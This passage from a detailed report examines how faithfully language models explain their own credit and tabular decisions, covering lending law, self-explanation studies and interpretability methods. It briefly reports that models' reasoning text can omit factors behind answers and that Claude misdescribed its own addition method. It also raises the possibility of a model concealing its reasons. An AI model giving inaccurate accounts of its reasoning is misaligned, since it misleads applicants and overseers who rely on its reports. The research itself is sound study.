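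Other choices could make the notices inaccurate. If the conditional rule attributed importance to an address not in the prompt, listing the address as a reason would break the requirement that reasons relate only to factors the system scored. A notice based on rankings averaged over 25 models could list a factor that the deployed model hardly used.

Caraker and colleagues use the same duty to illustrate instability. In their example, income and the debt ratio are strongly correlated, and each is the top factor in about half of 20 training runs, so the reason on the notice depends on the random seed. That is unsatisfactory for the applicant, but each notice could still accurately describe the model that made the decision. Since the rule allows several reasons, a lender can list both fields when they are nearly tied.

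The duty to give reasons has survived recent changes to the regulation. A final rule of April 2026 removed liability for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group, and made other changes to fair lending law. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the duty among the core changes, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* has the same wording on accurate reasons.

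The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows, however, that the agency withdrew its specific guidance on algorithms on 12 May 2025. This included a circular on complex algorithms and a later one that told lenders using artificial intelligence not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate. The regulation that the guidance interpreted still applies.

Colorado will add a duty that doesn't depend on attribution scores. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that, from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct errors. A bank that uses a language model could do much of what is required to show the data by giving applicants the fields in the prompt. An applicant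 could then notice that the income is wrong, whatever attribution score that field received.

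## What the model says about its own use of the features

AlMarri and colleagues estimate that they needed about 440 model calls to get Shapley values for one loan. Asking a language model which fields mattered takes one call, and the answer is in ordinary sentences. Whether the explanation is faithful depends partly on what kind of statement it is, and three kinds are easy to confuse.

A model may state a general belief about a column, for example that a higher debt ratio makes repayment less likely. This describes the model's own behaviour only if its outputs tend to fall as the debt ratio rises across many applicants. A model may also report on one decision, for example that the debt ratio of 38% held this applicant's score down to 0.52. To check that report, the lender has to change that applicant's fields. Reasoning text written before the score can influence it, but a report written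 afterwards can't.

A model's description of how it uses a feature can be accurate in general but wrong for a particular applicant. In the running example, a debt ratio above 45% lowers the output, so a general report that high debt lowers the score is accurate. But the output is flat around the applicant's ratio of 38%, so a report that paying off a little debt would have raised the score is false.

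### Stated directions against SHAP trends

AlMarri and colleagues published two comparisons of models' general statements about features with SHAP scores. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (October 2025), they calculated scores for 250 LendingClub loans and asked three small open models whether each feature affects an application positively, negatively or not at all. They then compared the answers with SHAP dependence plots for two features, the debt ratio and the sub-grade, which is LendingClub's own risk rating. All three models answered that the debt ratio has a negative effect, but Gemma-2-9B's plot had positive scores at high debt ratios. For the sub-grade, the answers agreed with the plots.

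One of the six comparisons shows a clear mismatch, which is weak support for the abstract's claim that self-explanations "often" fail to align with SHAP. An applicant would care most about the explanations given with each probability, but the paper reports no systematic results for them.

The same study compared the language models with LightGBM, a boosted-tree model trained on the loans, which predicted better (an AUC of 0.73 against 0.61 to 0.67). Higher interest rates raised LightGBM's predicted probability of repayment but lowered the probability predicted by all three language models. If a language model said that higher interest rates count against repayment, it would therefore be describing its own predictions correctly, but not LightGBM's.

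The December study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, is larger and gives agreement rates. AlMarri and colleagues tested four open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three prediction tasks: whether borrowers would repay loans, whether Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, and whether finance employees in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licences. For each of the 47 numeric columns across the tasks, the models answered "positive", "neutral" or "negative", once with the label alone and once with a short rationale.

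AlMarri and colleagues determined each column's true direction from the correlation between its values and its SHAP scores, using 250 rows per task. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and anything between as neutral. Random guessing among the three labels would match the true direction 33% of the time.

| Model | Agreement, label only | Agreement, with rationale | Average AUC |
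|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 0.637 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 0.526 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 28.9% | 37.2% | 0.614 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 0.551 |

They describe the gain from rationales as moderate but consistent. The gain is consistent in the averages, but in the underlying counts the rationale lowered agreement with SHAP in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Together, the four models matched SHAP on 78 of 188 answers with a rationale and 69 without. Mismatches were also common among the three most important columns. On the bankruptcy task, Qwen and Mistral each called their most important column positive, although that column's scores fell steeply as its values rose.

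AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models base their self-explanations on words in the column names, such as "cash" or "profit", and not on how they use the columns. That is plausible, but the study does not test it. They also found little agreement between the language models and LightGBM. The correlation between their feature rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of the effects matched for 55% to 60% of columns, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The language models and LightGBM therefore seem to use the columns differently, but that doesn't make the self-explanations wrong.

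### Problems with the comparison

The question in the December study is ambiguous. It named a column without showing a row and asked what "impact" the feature would have on the classification task, without mentioning higher values or the model's own outputs. In the bankruptcy task, the positive class is bankruptcy. A model could call profit "positive" because profit is good for a company, while the SHAP trend is negative because profit lowers the predicted probability of bankruptcy. The comparison would then count a sensible answer as an error.

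The loan task has no such conflict, because its positive class is full repayment, and agreement was highest there. With rationales, the four models together matched SHAP on 52% of loan columns, 36% of bankruptcy columns and 40% of licence columns. This is only a hint, because the counts are small and loan terms may be more familiar than ratios such as "constant capital / total assets". A clearer question would be whether the model's predicted probability of bankruptcy would rise, fall or stay the same if this value rose and the others did not change.

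Reducing each column to a correlation also loses information. If applicants aged 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80 get scores for age of −0.06, +0.03, +0.06, +0.03 and −0.06, the correlation is zero and the "true" label is neutral, although age moves the score by 0.12. Conversely, if a column raises the output by only 0.001 over its whole range, but does so in a straight line, the correlation is 1 and the answer "neutral" counts as wrong. Chance also affects labels near the cut-off. With 250 rows, a column whose scores are unrelated to its values would fall outside the neutral band about one time in nine.

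Some of the models predicted poorly. On the licence task, Llama had an AUC of 0.439 and Qwen had 0.433, both worse than guessing, although AlMarri and colleagues write that performance was consistently above chance. A model can use a column badly and still describe that use correctly, so poor predictions alone don't account for a false self-report. But if the outputs vary mostly for reasons unrelated to the columns, the SHAP trends will be noisy and no report could match them reliably. Noise can't fully explain the disagreement, because Llama's best agreement without a rationale, 60%, was on the licence task.

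The study also treats SHAP scores as the ground truth, although AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that using more feature orders or different background rows could change them. The bankruptcy columns are a difficult case because many are ratios with the same denominator, such as total assets. Replacing one ratio and keeping the others can produce accounts that no company could have. ICE curves would test the direction of a feature's effect more directly, but they can also produce impossible rows. Testing five values for each of 20 columns in 250 rows would take 25,000 model calls, compared with about 105,000 for the SHAP scores by the study's formula.

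The 33% baseline applies only to a model that picks labels at random. If 12 of 20 columns had a negative trend, a model that always answered "negative" would score 60% without using any information about its own behavior. AlMarri and colleagues recommend that future work report measures corrected for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

Given these objections, the study shows only that, for small models without task training, a model's stated view about a column is a poor guide to how SHAP describes that column's effect on the outputs. It does not establish how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from the question and the scoring.

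### Asking for a ranking

Li, Xu and Li (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, asked models to rank the columns by influence instead of giving directions. They tested nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini, on 15 tables, three of them about credit. They then removed one column at a time from all rows and measured the loss in accuracy:

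reliance on column j = accuracy with all columns − accuracy without column j.

A rank correlation measures how closely the model's stated ranking of the features agrees with the measured one. If a model ranks the debt ratio first, income second and time in the job third, but the measured order is debt ratio, time in the job, income, the correlation is 0.5. Li and colleagues report that the two rankings often disagreed, including in models that predicted well, and that only a small subset of models were both accurate and faithful.

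Measuring reliance by the change in accuracy when a column is removed avoids SHAP, but it can miss a column that changes many answers without changing accuracy. If removing income turns ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong, its measured reliance is zero, and a model that truthfully ranked income first would look unfaithful. Counting how many answers change, whether or not they were correct, would be closer to the question the models had to answer.

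### Weights chosen by the experimenters

A self-report is easier to judge if the experimenters decide beforehand what the model should rely on. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They invented tasks for 100 characters, each of whom always makes one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The two options differ in five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100. The character prefers the option with the higher total of weight times value.

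Suppose Macbeth is choosing between two condos that differ only in ceiling height, which he weights at +60, and floor area, which he weights at −30. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first condo has 0.8 for ceiling height and 0.2 for floor area, so it scores 48 − 6 = 42. The second has 0.3 and 0.9, so it scores 18 − 27 = −9, and Macbeth chooses the first. The fine-tuning data included 50 such choices per character, 5,000 in all, but not the weights.

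Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the fine-tuning had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models a choice and asked only how heavily they were weighting each attribute, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier decisions.

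The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 and 0.50. In a second round of fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, then asked them to report the weights for the other half. The researchers also tested 100 new characters with no planted weights, so the models relied on the preferences they already associated with a character in a given situation, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal.

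| Weights | Model | Correlation before training on reports | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Planted | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Not planted | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Not planted | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Random weights are a better standard for judging a model's reports than SHAP trends for loan columns, because the model can't infer the weights from common sense. A model can say that high debt is bad for an applicant because many people have written so, but nothing written about Macbeth implies that he dislikes floor space. As a check, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models the same questions without fine-tuning them. Those models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

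Estimating five weights from fifty choices leaves some error, which would lower the correlation even if every report were exact, so 0.54 may understate how accurate the reports are. The regression also assumes that the attributes' effects add up. That suits a rule the experimenters built as a sum, but a lender's model may combine income and debt in more complicated ways.

The results without planted weights are closer to the lender's situation but harder to interpret, because common views about cereal could shape both the choices and the reports and produce a correlation of 0.46 without any self-knowledge. The rise to 0.71 is stronger evidence of self-knowledge, since training on random weights teaches a model nothing about ordinary preferences. However, the training might have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently.

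### Accurate reports without introspection

Plunkett and colleagues say that their models may not be introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have changed both how the model chooses and what it tends to say about its choices. The model's report would then be accurate without depending on the process it describes.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, calls this problem causal bypassing. In genuine introspection, training changes an internal state that then produces the report, whereas in a causal bypass, training changes the state and the report separately. The essay argues that reports from stored self-knowledge are more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, if a lender fine-tuned its model again to stop using income, a report that depends on the decision process should change too, but a stored statement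 such as "income matters a lot to me" could stay the same.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides direct evidence that this can happen. Models trained only to report correctly on internal signals, such as the activity of single neurons, were accurate under normal conditions. When the researchers altered the signals, the reports mostly failed to reflect the changes. Training that also rewarded correct reports about altered signals removed most of the problem. The signals were not weights on table columns, so the result shows that there is a risk in the loan case but not how large it is.

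In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) take a stricter view. They hold that a report counts as introspection only if it uses information unavailable from the input and the model forms a representation of its own states. They call the experiment with planted weights the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but agree that the models may have retrieved a stored fact.

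Singh and colleagues show that a test can easily miss the first requirement. In earlier experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, which looked like self-knowledge. But simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels as well or better. Similarly, a correct statement about the income field could come from the word "income" alone.

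They also point out that an outsider can estimate the planted weights by watching enough choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The models therefore reported only what their behaviour could also reveal. A lender might save time by asking a model for its weights, and could still check the answer by measuring them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) has the more ambitious aim of training models to describe their internal mechanisms as well as their outputs.

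### Asking what would change the answer

Applicants often want to know what they could have done differently. The lender can ask the model for a counterfactual self-explanation, which describes a change to the application that would have altered the output, and test it by calling the model once more with that change.

Suppose the lender approves applicants with a score of at least 0.55. If the model writes that an income of 50,000 would have been enough for this applicant, rerunning the prompt with that income gives 0.56, so the advice is correct. If it writes that cutting the debt ratio to 32% would have been enough, the rerun gives only 0.52, so the advice is wrong. Advising an income of 115,000 would also be correct, since the rerun gives 0.67, but it asks for more than the applicant needs.

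Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested such answers with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The changes the models proposed did not always alter their predictions. When asked which parts of the input had mattered, the models gave selections that largely matched human judgement but did not fully follow their own decisions. Randl and colleagues interpret these selections as guesses based on training data.

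For counterfactuals, their proposed remedy is to sample many varied suggestions, rerun the model on each and keep those that work. If each suggestion independently has a 30% chance of working, the probability that at least one of nine works is 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96%. In their experiments, this method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

This method's reliability comes from rerunning the prompt with the proposed values. A random search over incomes and debt ratios could also find values that pass this test, but it would fail more often first. The model helps by proposing sensible candidates, which matters when there are 21 fields. If it proposes a higher income, the lender should lower the debt ratio to match before rerunning the prompt.

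### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

A model's report on one decision should also help someone predict what the model would do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took rows from seven tabular datasets, on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and wrote them as short descriptions.

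For each case, the model gave a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a second real case from the same table, usually one that differed in at most two fields. They did this once with the explanation and once without it. Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

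An explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, which is a gain of 33%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and smallest for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, at 6.0%.

Some explanations made predictions worse, and in roughly 5% to 15% of cases all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading one. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and hitting four men, or swerving and hitting four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were exchanged, it swerved, contrary to that principle. Not every failed prediction is caused by the explanation, because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. For Qwen3-32B, this randomness alone limited the possible gain to 77.8%,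 but the actual gain was only 35.6%.

An explanation could also help just by giving sensible reasons for the answer, even if it contains no self-knowledge. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the replacements.

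Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. They may well be right, but explanations borrowed from another model that knew only the case and the answer gave readers 88% to 95% of the benefit.

On the income dataset, explanations were misleading more often when the second case differed in education or occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had no clear effect, which is mildly reassuring about whether explanations hide discrimination. This doesn't rule out that a model uses sex or race, because the study measured how often explanations mislead, not how much each field influences the model.

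### Reasoning written before the answer

Most current models can write reasoning text before they answer. This text seems a better source than an explanation added afterwards, because the answer depends on it. Mayne and colleagues repeated their test with reasoning text in place of the explanations and reached the same conclusions. The reasoning text helped predict behaviour, but imperfectly.

The main danger is that the model's reasoning omits a field that affects its output. Suppose the reasoning about the applicant discusses income and debt but never mentions the two years in the job. If deleting that line and letting the model reason again raises the output from 0.52 to 0.62, the field affected the output. The reasoning can also discuss a field at length even though changing that field makes no difference.

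Earlier researchers tested for omissions by placing a misleading cue in the prompt and checking whether a model that followed the cue disclosed it. Plunkett and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) for the finding that reasoning text does not always reflect the factors behind an answer. Mayne and colleagues object that such tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models seldom follow the cues. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it has no viable dedicated evaluations of whether reasoning is faithful.

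Ordinary table fields avoid that difficulty, since a competent model should respond to a relevant change in income or age whether or not anyone is trying to mislead it. But the prediction test averages over thousands of cases, so it can't verify the reasoning behind a single refusal, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not suffice when a worst-case guarantee is needed. They also studied models with no obvious incentive to misreport, so their results may not extend to a model that benefits from concealing its reasons.

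### How far the results conflict

The negative result from AlMarri and colleagues and the positive one from Plunkett and colleagues look less opposed when expressed on a similar scale. If learned and reported weights were normally distributed around zero with a correlation of r, they would have the same sign with a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.54 this is about 68%. Guessing gives 50%, so the reports are about 36% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Gemma-2-9B's 57.2% is also about 36% of the way, because guessing there gives 33%.

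| Study | What the model described | Standard of comparison | Share of the distance from baseline to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues, December | direction of a column's effect, no row shown | SHAP trend | −6% to 36% with a rationale |
| Plunkett and colleagues, GPT-4o | weights in one type of choice | weights estimated from choices | 36%, or 53% after training on reports |
| Mayne and colleagues | reasons for one answer | answers to similar cases | 11% to 37% |

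The highest figures are similar partly by coincidence, since the studies measure different things and the conversion for GPT-4o is rough. Still, in every study the best models did clearly better than their baselines, but no model's self-reports were close to perfect. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude's stated rules failed to fit the data in 14 of 20 small tasks. This is compatible with the other results, because a complete rule is harder to state than a direction or a main reason.

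Column names don't fully determine a model's self-reports, at least after fine-tuning on thousands of choices. The fine-tuned GPT-4o reported weights that contradicted common sense, such as a preference for low ceilings. This conflicts with AlMarri and colleagues' suspicion that models simply report what the names suggest. But a small model with no such training may have little to report about its use of "total liabilities" beyond what the name suggests.

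The lender's case, a question about one applicant put to a current model without fine-tuning, falls between these designs. Mayne and colleagues come closest, but they sorted numbers into bands such as "between 40 and 50 years old", so their results don't show whether a model can produce a correct explanation such as "an income of 42,000 was too low, and 50,000 would have been enough".

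## From the influence of inputs to the computation inside the model

Suppose a language model approves a loan applicant and writes that it subtracted the debt payments from the income and found the remainder sufficient. The lender can change the income, run the model again and confirm that income affects the decision. This test does not show that the model subtracted anything, because it could have reached the same decision another way.

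### The same-function argument

The general argument for a gap between influence and computation runs as follows:

1. Attribution scores and dependence plots use only the model's outputs for chosen inputs.
2. Different computations can produce the same output for every input.
3. These methods therefore give the same explanation for both computations.
4. To explain a model's reasoning is to tell such computations apart.
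5. So these methods do not explain a model's reasoning.

Two invented loan programs illustrate it. Both take a yearly income and yearly debt payments, with three possible values for each. Program A subtracts the payments from the income and approves if at least 25,000 is left. Program B does no arithmetic and looks up the answer in this table:

| Income | Payments of 10,000 | Payments of 16,000 | Payments of 24,000 |
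|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 42,000 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 65,000 | approve | approve | approve |

The programs agree on all nine combinations, so every score and curve is the same for both. If all nine combinations are equally common, the approval rate is 5/9 overall, 2/3 among applicants with an income of 42,000, and 2/3 among those with payments of 16,000. For an applicant with both values, each field's interventional Shapley value is (1/9 + 1/3)/2 ≈ 0.22 under either program.

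The programs agree only because nobody can enter any other values. If the lender allows an income of 50,000 with payments of 24,000, program A approves because 26,000 is left after the payments. Program B has no row for these values, and if it uses the nearest income, 42,000, it refuses. Lenders test real models on a tiny share of the possible inputs, so two models that matched in every test may still differ on other inputs, and further tests can reveal the difference.

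A model's size also rules out some computations. With 21 fields and ten possible values for each, there are 10²¹ combinations, so a model with 8 billion weights can't have stored an answer for every one. But outputs can never narrow the possibilities to a single computation. For example, checking whether income minus payments is at least 25,000 always gives the same answer as checking whether income is at least payments plus 25,000.

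Few people would call that a difference in reasoning, so the fourth step of the argument needs a qualification. An explanation only has to distinguish between computations if their differences matter for its purpose. The difference between subtraction and lookup matters if the lender wants to predict how the model will treat unfamiliar applicants, or what will happen after someone changes the model. For example, to require a remainder of 30,000, the lender changes one number in program A but has to find and change the affected entry in program B.

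For other purposes, knowing the function is enough. An applicant who asks whether an income of 50,000 would change the decision needs only the model's output at that income. Regulation B requires lenders to name the factors that counted against an applicant, but not to describe how the system combined them.

### Gradients, relevance and attention

The argument also covers gradients. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, but any two networks that compute the same function of the embeddings have the same gradients with respect to those embeddings. A method can therefore use the weights without explaining the internal computation.

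Relevance propagation, by contrast, depends on how a network computes its output. It starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the inputs. Suppose the applicant has 3 points for income and 1 for debt. One network returns the income points. Another adds the debt point to get 4, then subtracts it, so it also returns 3. A common rule passes relevance back only through positive contributions. Under this rule, income gets all 3 points of relevance in the first network. In the second, all 3 points go to the sum of 4, which passes three quarters to income and one quarter to debt, so income gets 2.25 and debt gets 0.75.

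The scores differ even though the functions are the same. They show that the second network processed the debt, but nobody could infer from 2.25 and 0.75 that it added the debt and then subtracted it.

Attention weights also depend on the implementation, but they are easy to misread as influence. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied 16 models that answered questions about tables. They measured each input's contribution to the output by multiplying its attention weights by the content that those weights pass on. The general instructions in the prompt received a large share of the attention but contributed little. The table received a modest share, but its contribution was substantial and grew in the later layers. A model could therefore give the income line a high weight but take almost no information from it.

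### Probes, patching and attribution graphs

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain a particular quantity. For the applicant, the researcher takes the activations h at one token and one layer, and fits

ẑ = w · h + b

to a known quantity z, such as the income left after debt payments. If the formula predicts z well for new applicants, information about the remainder is present at that point in the network.

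This does not show that the model subtracts. Suppose one coordinate of h contains the income in thousands, 42, and another contains the payments, 16. A probe with weights of +1 and −1 then returns 26, but the probe did the subtraction, and the model may never use the difference. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) distinguishes in general between probing, which tests whether a quantity can be decoded, and activation patching, which tests whether the model uses it.

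Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To trace the effect of income, the researcher needs two prompts that differ only in the income and split into the same number of tokens:

1. Run the prompt with an income of 65,000 and store all activations. The output is 0.60.
2. Run the prompt with an income of 30,000. The output is 0.45.
3. Run the second prompt again, but at layer 10 replace the activations at the income tokens with the stored ones. Suppose the output rises to 0.57.
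4. Calculate how much of the gap between the first two outputs the replacement closed.

For the last step, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, use the formula

effect = (LD_patched − LD_low) / (LD_high − LD_low),

written here with "high" and "low" for the two incomes. LD is the difference between the raw scores of the two possible answers, which for yes and no equals the log odds. The three outputs have log odds of 0.405 (high), −0.201 (low) and 0.282 (patched), so the effect is 0.483/0.606 = 0.80. Repeating the replacement elsewhere might give these results:

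| Activations replaced | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| income tokens, layer 10 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| income tokens, layer 25 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| last token of the prompt, layer 25 | 0.59 | 0.93 |

By layer 25, the information about income has moved from the income line to the last token, where the model produces its answer. The table shows where the information is, but not whether the model subtracted anything on the way.

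Distinguishing subtraction from lookup requires a more specific test. Suppose an applicant has an income of 42,000 and payments of 24,000, leaving a remainder of 18,000, and the model rejects the application. The researcher finds a direction in the activations that tracks the remainder, then sets the activations along that direction to the value for a remainder of 41,000. If the model uses the remainder, it should now approve the application. The researcher must also check that the activations still encode the original income and payments. Otherwise the edit may have altered the encoded income, which would also change the decision of a lookup program.

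Probes and patching both need a guess about what to look for. An attribution graph maps many steps of a model's computation on one prompt at once. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token separately, with a component that is trained to imitate them and is easier to interpret. This component represents activations as a set of features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. The graph connects input tokens, features and possible outputs by their direct effects on one another.

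The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, describes a tool that builds such graphs. The tool adds "error nodes" for whatever the imitation fails to reproduce, and it lets users set a feature to a chosen value and measure how the output changes. This check is important because someone might label a feature in the applicant's graph "high debt", and that label is only an interpretation until an intervention confirms it.

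### How models find a cell

Zhang and colleagues used probes and patching to find out how a language model locates one value in a table. They generated tables with random contents, so the model could not answer from memory, and asked questions such as what score Alice has. Each row was on its own line, with vertical bars between cells. Most of their results are for Qwen3-4B, an open model that answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

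They describe three stages. In layers 1 to 16, the model matches the names in the question to the row and column headers. In layers 17 to 23, it finds the cell's position, and from layer 24 on it passes the cell's value to the end of the prompt. Switching off 20 attention heads that link the question to the right row header reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Switching off 20 heads that link it to the column header reduced accuracy less than switching off 20 random heads, so the model must identify columns in some other way.

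The model appears to count the bars. A linear probe predicted a cell's column number from the activations with an R² of 0.954. The predicted number rose along each row and reset to zero at the start of the next. Zhang and colleagues then swapped columns and patched heads that carry position information. The effect was 0.958 for heads chosen by their activity at the bars and 0.025 for heads chosen by their activity at the cells. They could also move the model's focus several columns to the right by adding a multiple of one fixed direction to the activations, although shifts to the left had weaker effects.

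This matters for attribution by deletion. Suppose a prompt lists past borrowers in such a table and ends with the applicant's row, "42000 | 38% | 2". If the lender deletes "42000 |", the debt ratio becomes the first value in the row, and a model that counts bars may read 38% as the income. The score for income would then include the effect of this confusion. Deleting only the number and keeping the bar should prevent this. The problem is probably smaller for a row such as "income: 42000, debt ratio: 38%", where each value is next to its name.

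Wang and colleagues tested models on 2,000 questions about real tables from four public benchmarks. They found that attention spreads over the whole table in the early layers and concentrates on the relevant cells in the middle layers. When they blocked all attention to the table in the first or second quarter of the layers, accuracy fell by 44 to 65 percentage points. Blocking it in the last quarter had little effect on Llama models but lowered the accuracy of Qwen models as much as blocking it elsewhere.

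The test by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that the models need access to the table in those layers. They draw a stronger conclusion, that the pattern of scanning first and focusing later is essential. Showing that the pattern itself matters would require changing how attention spreads over the table without blocking access to the table.

A model's focus can also depend on how the table is arranged. *The Power of Order* (2026) looks for orders of rows and columns that cause wrong answers without changing the content. In one example, about attendance at sports matches, rearranging the table reduced the model's attention on the correct competition to less than a quarter and on the correct figure to less than a third. This fits the explanation that the model focused on the wrong part of the table, but changes in attention alone can't establish it.

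Finding a cell is also only a small part of predicting from a row. Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude could copy an answer column from among 60 others but could not combine that many columns into a good prediction.

### Numbers, units and sums

A model needs some representation of an income's size to use that income. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes on seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, a probe recovered the size of numbers with a typical error of 2.3% in simple artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers.

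They also asked the models which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, but probes on their activations were right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. The activations therefore contained information that the models apparently did not use. However, the comparison favours the probes, because Yuchi and colleagues trained them on the task and gave the models only one example. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%.

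Researchers disagree about how models represent the size of numbers. Levy and Geva found a separate circular pattern for each digit, while other studies found numbers arranged along a line or a logarithmic scale. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that a logarithmic scale looks nearly straight over short ranges, so the linear and logarithmic findings can both be right. In its tests, the logarithm of a number explained 55% to 63% of the variation in how far apart the representations were, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%. This comparison does not fully settle whether Levy and Geva's patterns matter more, because it measured the effect of how many digits a number has, not which digits they are.

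Units add another step. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. An exact method would convert both to the same unit and compare the results. On a logarithmic scale, the difference that decides the answer is

log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ −0.04,

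so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when this difference was large and made many errors when it was close to zero.

Sasaki and colleagues then fitted linear surrogates to the models' preferences between the two answers. For Qwen3-4B on metric lengths, they compared a surrogate that uses the exact difference with one that uses only two crude cues, namely which number is larger and which unit is larger. Over all questions, the cues explained 82% of the variation and the exact difference explained 69%. For close comparisons, the cues explained 76% and the exact difference explained 2%. Changing the activations along directions that match the number and unit cues shifted the answers as expected.

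The outputs alone provided a lot of evidence here, because the pattern of errors counts against exact conversion. The interventions added evidence that the model uses the two cues internally, and that the cues don't just summarize its answers.

The finding suggests a risk for prompts that mix pay periods. If one applicant earns 4,000 a month and another earns 42,000 a year, the number cue favours the second and the unit cue the first. The first earns more, at 48,000 a year, but the difference is only 0.06 on the same scale, well within the range where the models often erred. Sasaki and colleagues tested lengths and masses, so nobody knows yet whether models handle pay the same way.

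Addition is the clearest case of a model describing a different method from the one it used. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

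Both methods give 95, so checking the answer can't show that the description is false. Similarly, a model assessing an applicant could combine a rough impression of income and debt with a few stored associations, then describe a careful calculation of the remaining income.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes addition differently. It reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by combining rotations. On a circle with ten positions, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same as 180, the position of 5. Claude's second route could obtain the last digit this way, so the two accounts may partly describe the same process at different levels of detail.

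*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that when models write a sum from left to right, they check only the next digit for a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so the first digit of the sum depends on whether the ones carry. A model that checks only the tens can't determine whether to start with 3 or 4.

In all of these studies of addition, the models had an explicit sum to solve, but a model predicting whether an applicant will repay may do no arithmetic.

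### Models built for tables

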